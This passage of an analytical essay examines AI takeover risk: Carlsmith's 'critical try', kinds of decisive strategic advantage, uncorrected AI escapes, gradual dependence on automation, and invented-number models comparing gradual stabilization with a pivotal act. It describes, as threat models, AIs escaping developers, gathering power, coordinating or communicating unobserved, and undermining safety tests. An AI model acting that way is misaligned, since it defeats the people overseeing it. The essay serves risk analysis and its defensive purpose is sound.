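People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. With AI, they can still learn from failures short of extinction, for instance by catching a system that tries to take over and fails. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that safe conditions for testing AI may not be similar enough, perhaps because the systems themselves undermine the tests. He separates this worry about how much people can learn from the claim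 that a critical try will come.

He looks for the critical try at the point where AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, people's survival depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
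| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any one AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and its members are able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if enough AIs sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting communication between AIs would not prevent it |
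| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have more time to correct each case |

A world of AI services like Drexler's is designed to avoid the first kind, since each system has a bounded task, but it does less about the second. Defence against a superhuman AI hacker may require a superhuman AI defender, and as AI takes over more of the protection, more of the world's power runs through AI systems. To limit this, Carlsmith mentions using tools that are not agents, favoring technologies that make defence easier than attack, and keeping AIs from communicating unobserved. He expects the last of these to be difficult with highly superhuman systems, and it was already difficult with OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

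The difference between the last two kinds depends on error latency. Carlsmith imagines that one AI escapes from its developer and starts gathering power, and an unconnected AI does the same in another country. If the second escape comes six months after the first instead of a few days, people may already have dealt with the first. Judging by the record of 2026, six months would have been plenty of time to notice a case like the Medicare break-in, but perhaps not one like Anthropic's January incident.

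A simple calculation shows how much quick correction helps. Suppose six such escapes happen each year, at random times, and people lose control if three are uncorrected at once. If noticing and correcting each one takes two months, an average of one is uncorrected at any moment, and the chance that at least three are uncorrected is about 8 percent. If it takes one week, that chance falls to about 1 in 4,300. Correcting escapes nearly nine times faster therefore makes the chance about 340 times smaller.

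That calculation assumes the escapes are independent, but Carlsmith gives reasons to expect they would not be. A war or natural disaster could improve many AIs' chances at once. One AI's open attempt could also prompt others to join in, because they expect to share the gains or fear that people will tighten security afterwards.

He also notes that there may be no clear moment when an AI first gains a decisive advantage. Each new system might have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last, so people might not know that a critical try had begun.

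### Small steps toward a point of no return

If people may not recognize the moment, they could also pass it while taking a series of small, sensible steps. Carlsmith quotes a scenario by Paul Christiano in which society relies more and more on automated systems until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A conflict, disaster or cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures. The mistake is relying on automation to that extent, and people would have made it years before anything went wrong.

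Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each step hands another 1 percent of a country's essential work to AI services, and that the country can survive only if at least 40 percent of the work continues. Before each step, officials ask whether the country could cope if the new service failed. The answer is always yes, because people and other services can easily make up for 1 percent. The sixty-first step passes this test like the others, but it leaves people doing only 39 percent of the work, so the country could no longer survive if every AI service failed at once.

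A gradual process can even pass the point of no return between steps. Suppose AI services take over half of the essential work on a single day and never take over any more. The people who used to do that half could return to it at first, but their ability to do so halves every five years as they retire and forget. If the country needs 70 percent of the work done, it loses the ability to recover after about 6.6 years, on a day when nobody makes a decision that could be reviewed.

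A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that people could lose control in this way before any AI gains a decisive advantage. On this view, a critical try is the start of a process that people are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly, because they can't or won't. The case where they won't is a form of Collingridge's dilemma. A country might technically be able to return to manual work in the fourth year, but by then it would have to give up much of what the services had made possible.

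A gradual plan can guard against this kind of accumulation, but not with its ordinary checks. Someone has to test the total, as German engineers did when they added up their solar installations. Before each step, and every year even if no new service had started, people would have to ask whether they could recover if all AI services failed together. They could answer part of this question with drills in which a hospital or a port works for a week without AI. The drills would be expensive and unpopular, and a hospital might manage well only because its suppliers still had their AI services.

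A pivotal act may also commit people to something they can't undo, but it has an advantage over gradual stabilization because those who carry it out know when they are making that commitment.

### A comparison with invented numbers

The dispute involves several unknown quantities, and a simple model shows how they affect each other. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose gradual stabilization takes ten years, with a 2 percent chance each year that someone outside the plan causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that the plan has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, one that would be catastrophic if nobody corrected it, and that people correct a share *c* of such mistakes in time. The single decisive act has the same chance of a serious mistake. It removes the outside danger at once, but nobody can correct its mistakes.

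The act then has a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. The gradual plan succeeds only if no outside catastrophe occurs in ten years and no serious mistake goes uncorrected, so its risk is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ · (1 − 0.3·(1 − *c*)).

If people correct 80 percent of serious mistakes in time, the gradual plan's risk is about 23 percent, and it is better than the single act. If they correct 40 percent, the risk is about 33 percent and the act is better. The two are equal when *c* is about 52 percent. The gradual plan's risk falls in a straight line as *c* rises, so someone who is unsure about *c* can use its average. For example, if 80 and 40 percent seem equally likely, the risk is about 28 percent.

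Even if people corrected every mistake, the gradual plan would still have a risk of about 18 percent, all of it from outside. The yearly outside risk therefore matters at least as much as *c*.

| Outside risk per year | Gradual plan's risk if *c* is 80% | If *c* is 40% | Value of *c* at which the plans tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| 2% | 23% | 33% | 52% |
| 3% | 31% | 40% | 83% |
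| 4% | 38% | 45% | None: the act is always better |

Yudkowsky would put the outside risk far above 4 percent a year. If he is right, whether mistakes surface in time hardly affects the choice, because the world will not last long enough for people to correct them. At about 6.7 percent a year, even an act with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe would be as good as a gradual plan that corrected every mistake. Someone who thinks the outside risk is 1 percent a year needs much less confidence in people's ability to correct mistakes to prefer the gradual plan.

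### Changing the assumptions

The model treats the act as completely irreversible, which may be too pessimistic. For example, if an AI disabled chip factories by mistake, people could still rebuild them. If people could correct a fifth of the act's serious mistakes, its risk would fall to 24 percent, and the gradual plan would have to correct about 77 percent of its own to match it. If they could correct more than about 39 percent, the act would be better than even a gradual plan that corrected all of its serious mistakes. But the most likely source of a serious mistake is the AI itself, and an AI strong enough to stop every other project could probably also stop people from correcting it.

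Assuming that both plans have the same chance of a serious mistake may understate the act's risk. The act needs a far more capable AI than any single service does, working in conditions nobody has tested. If Critch is right about the fear that such a plan would create, its developers would also be working in a race. If the act had a 40 percent chance of a serious mistake, it would be worse than the gradual plan if *c* exceeded 11 percent. If that chance were above about 43 percent, the act would be worse even if the gradual plan never corrected anything.

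On the other hand, a gradual plan can go wrong at many more steps. Its 30 percent figure has to cover all of them, including the slow growth of dependence, and could easily be too low.

The act also removes the outside danger "at once" only if someone can already carry it out. If developers need three more years to build a powerful enough AI, the outside risk during those years brings the act's total risk to about 34 percent. The gradual plan then has to correct only 35 percent of its mistakes to do as well.

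Treating the outside risk as constant is another simplification. The risk should fall during the ten years if early protections work, which favors the gradual plan, but it will rise if AI becomes cheaper and more capable faster than the protections improve. *AGI Ruin* assumes the risk will rise, and the model can't show whether that assumption is right.

Slowing AI development could also change the outside risk, depending on what slows down. Suppose a general slowdown halves the outside risk to 1 percent a year but also delays the AI services that the gradual plan needs, so the plan takes twenty years instead of ten. The total outside risk is still about 18 percent. A slowdown reduces that total only if it delays dangerous projects more than it delays protective services.

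Even a general slowdown could raise *c*, by giving people more time to recognize and repair a mistake before the point of no return. Suppose the total time they need follows an exponential distribution, and they correct 40 percent of serious mistakes in time. If the time available doubles, they correct 64 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the gradual plan's risk falls from 33 to 27 percent, which makes it better than the single decisive act.

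Some proposals go beyond slowing down. *Irretrievability* argues that no wise engineer would try to build superhuman AI with anything like present methods. In the 2025 discussion of the book, one participant wanted developers to reach failure rates close to zero on their own safety tests before going further. Another warned that researchers who concentrate on reducing a failure rate may mistake the lower rate for progress. In the model, requiring near-zero failure rates helps only if it removes serious mistakes or makes them easier to find. If developers meet the requirement by training systems until the tests find nothing, *c* may fall while the test results improve.

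Extra time also makes the future harder to predict. A commenter on *The problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if people worked with AI of nearly human ability for three years before anyone had a clearly superhuman system, it would be much more complicated to judge whether AI would take over. Those years might reveal the errors that matter, or they might only give people time to come to depend on systems with undetected errors.

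A slowdown would also help a pivotal act, because its developers could prepare more carefully. If the outside risk were 1 percent a year, waiting five years would be worthwhile if preparation cut the act's chance of a serious mistake from 30 percent to below about 26 percent. If the outside risk were 4 percent a year, the chance of a mistake would have to fall below about 14 percent.
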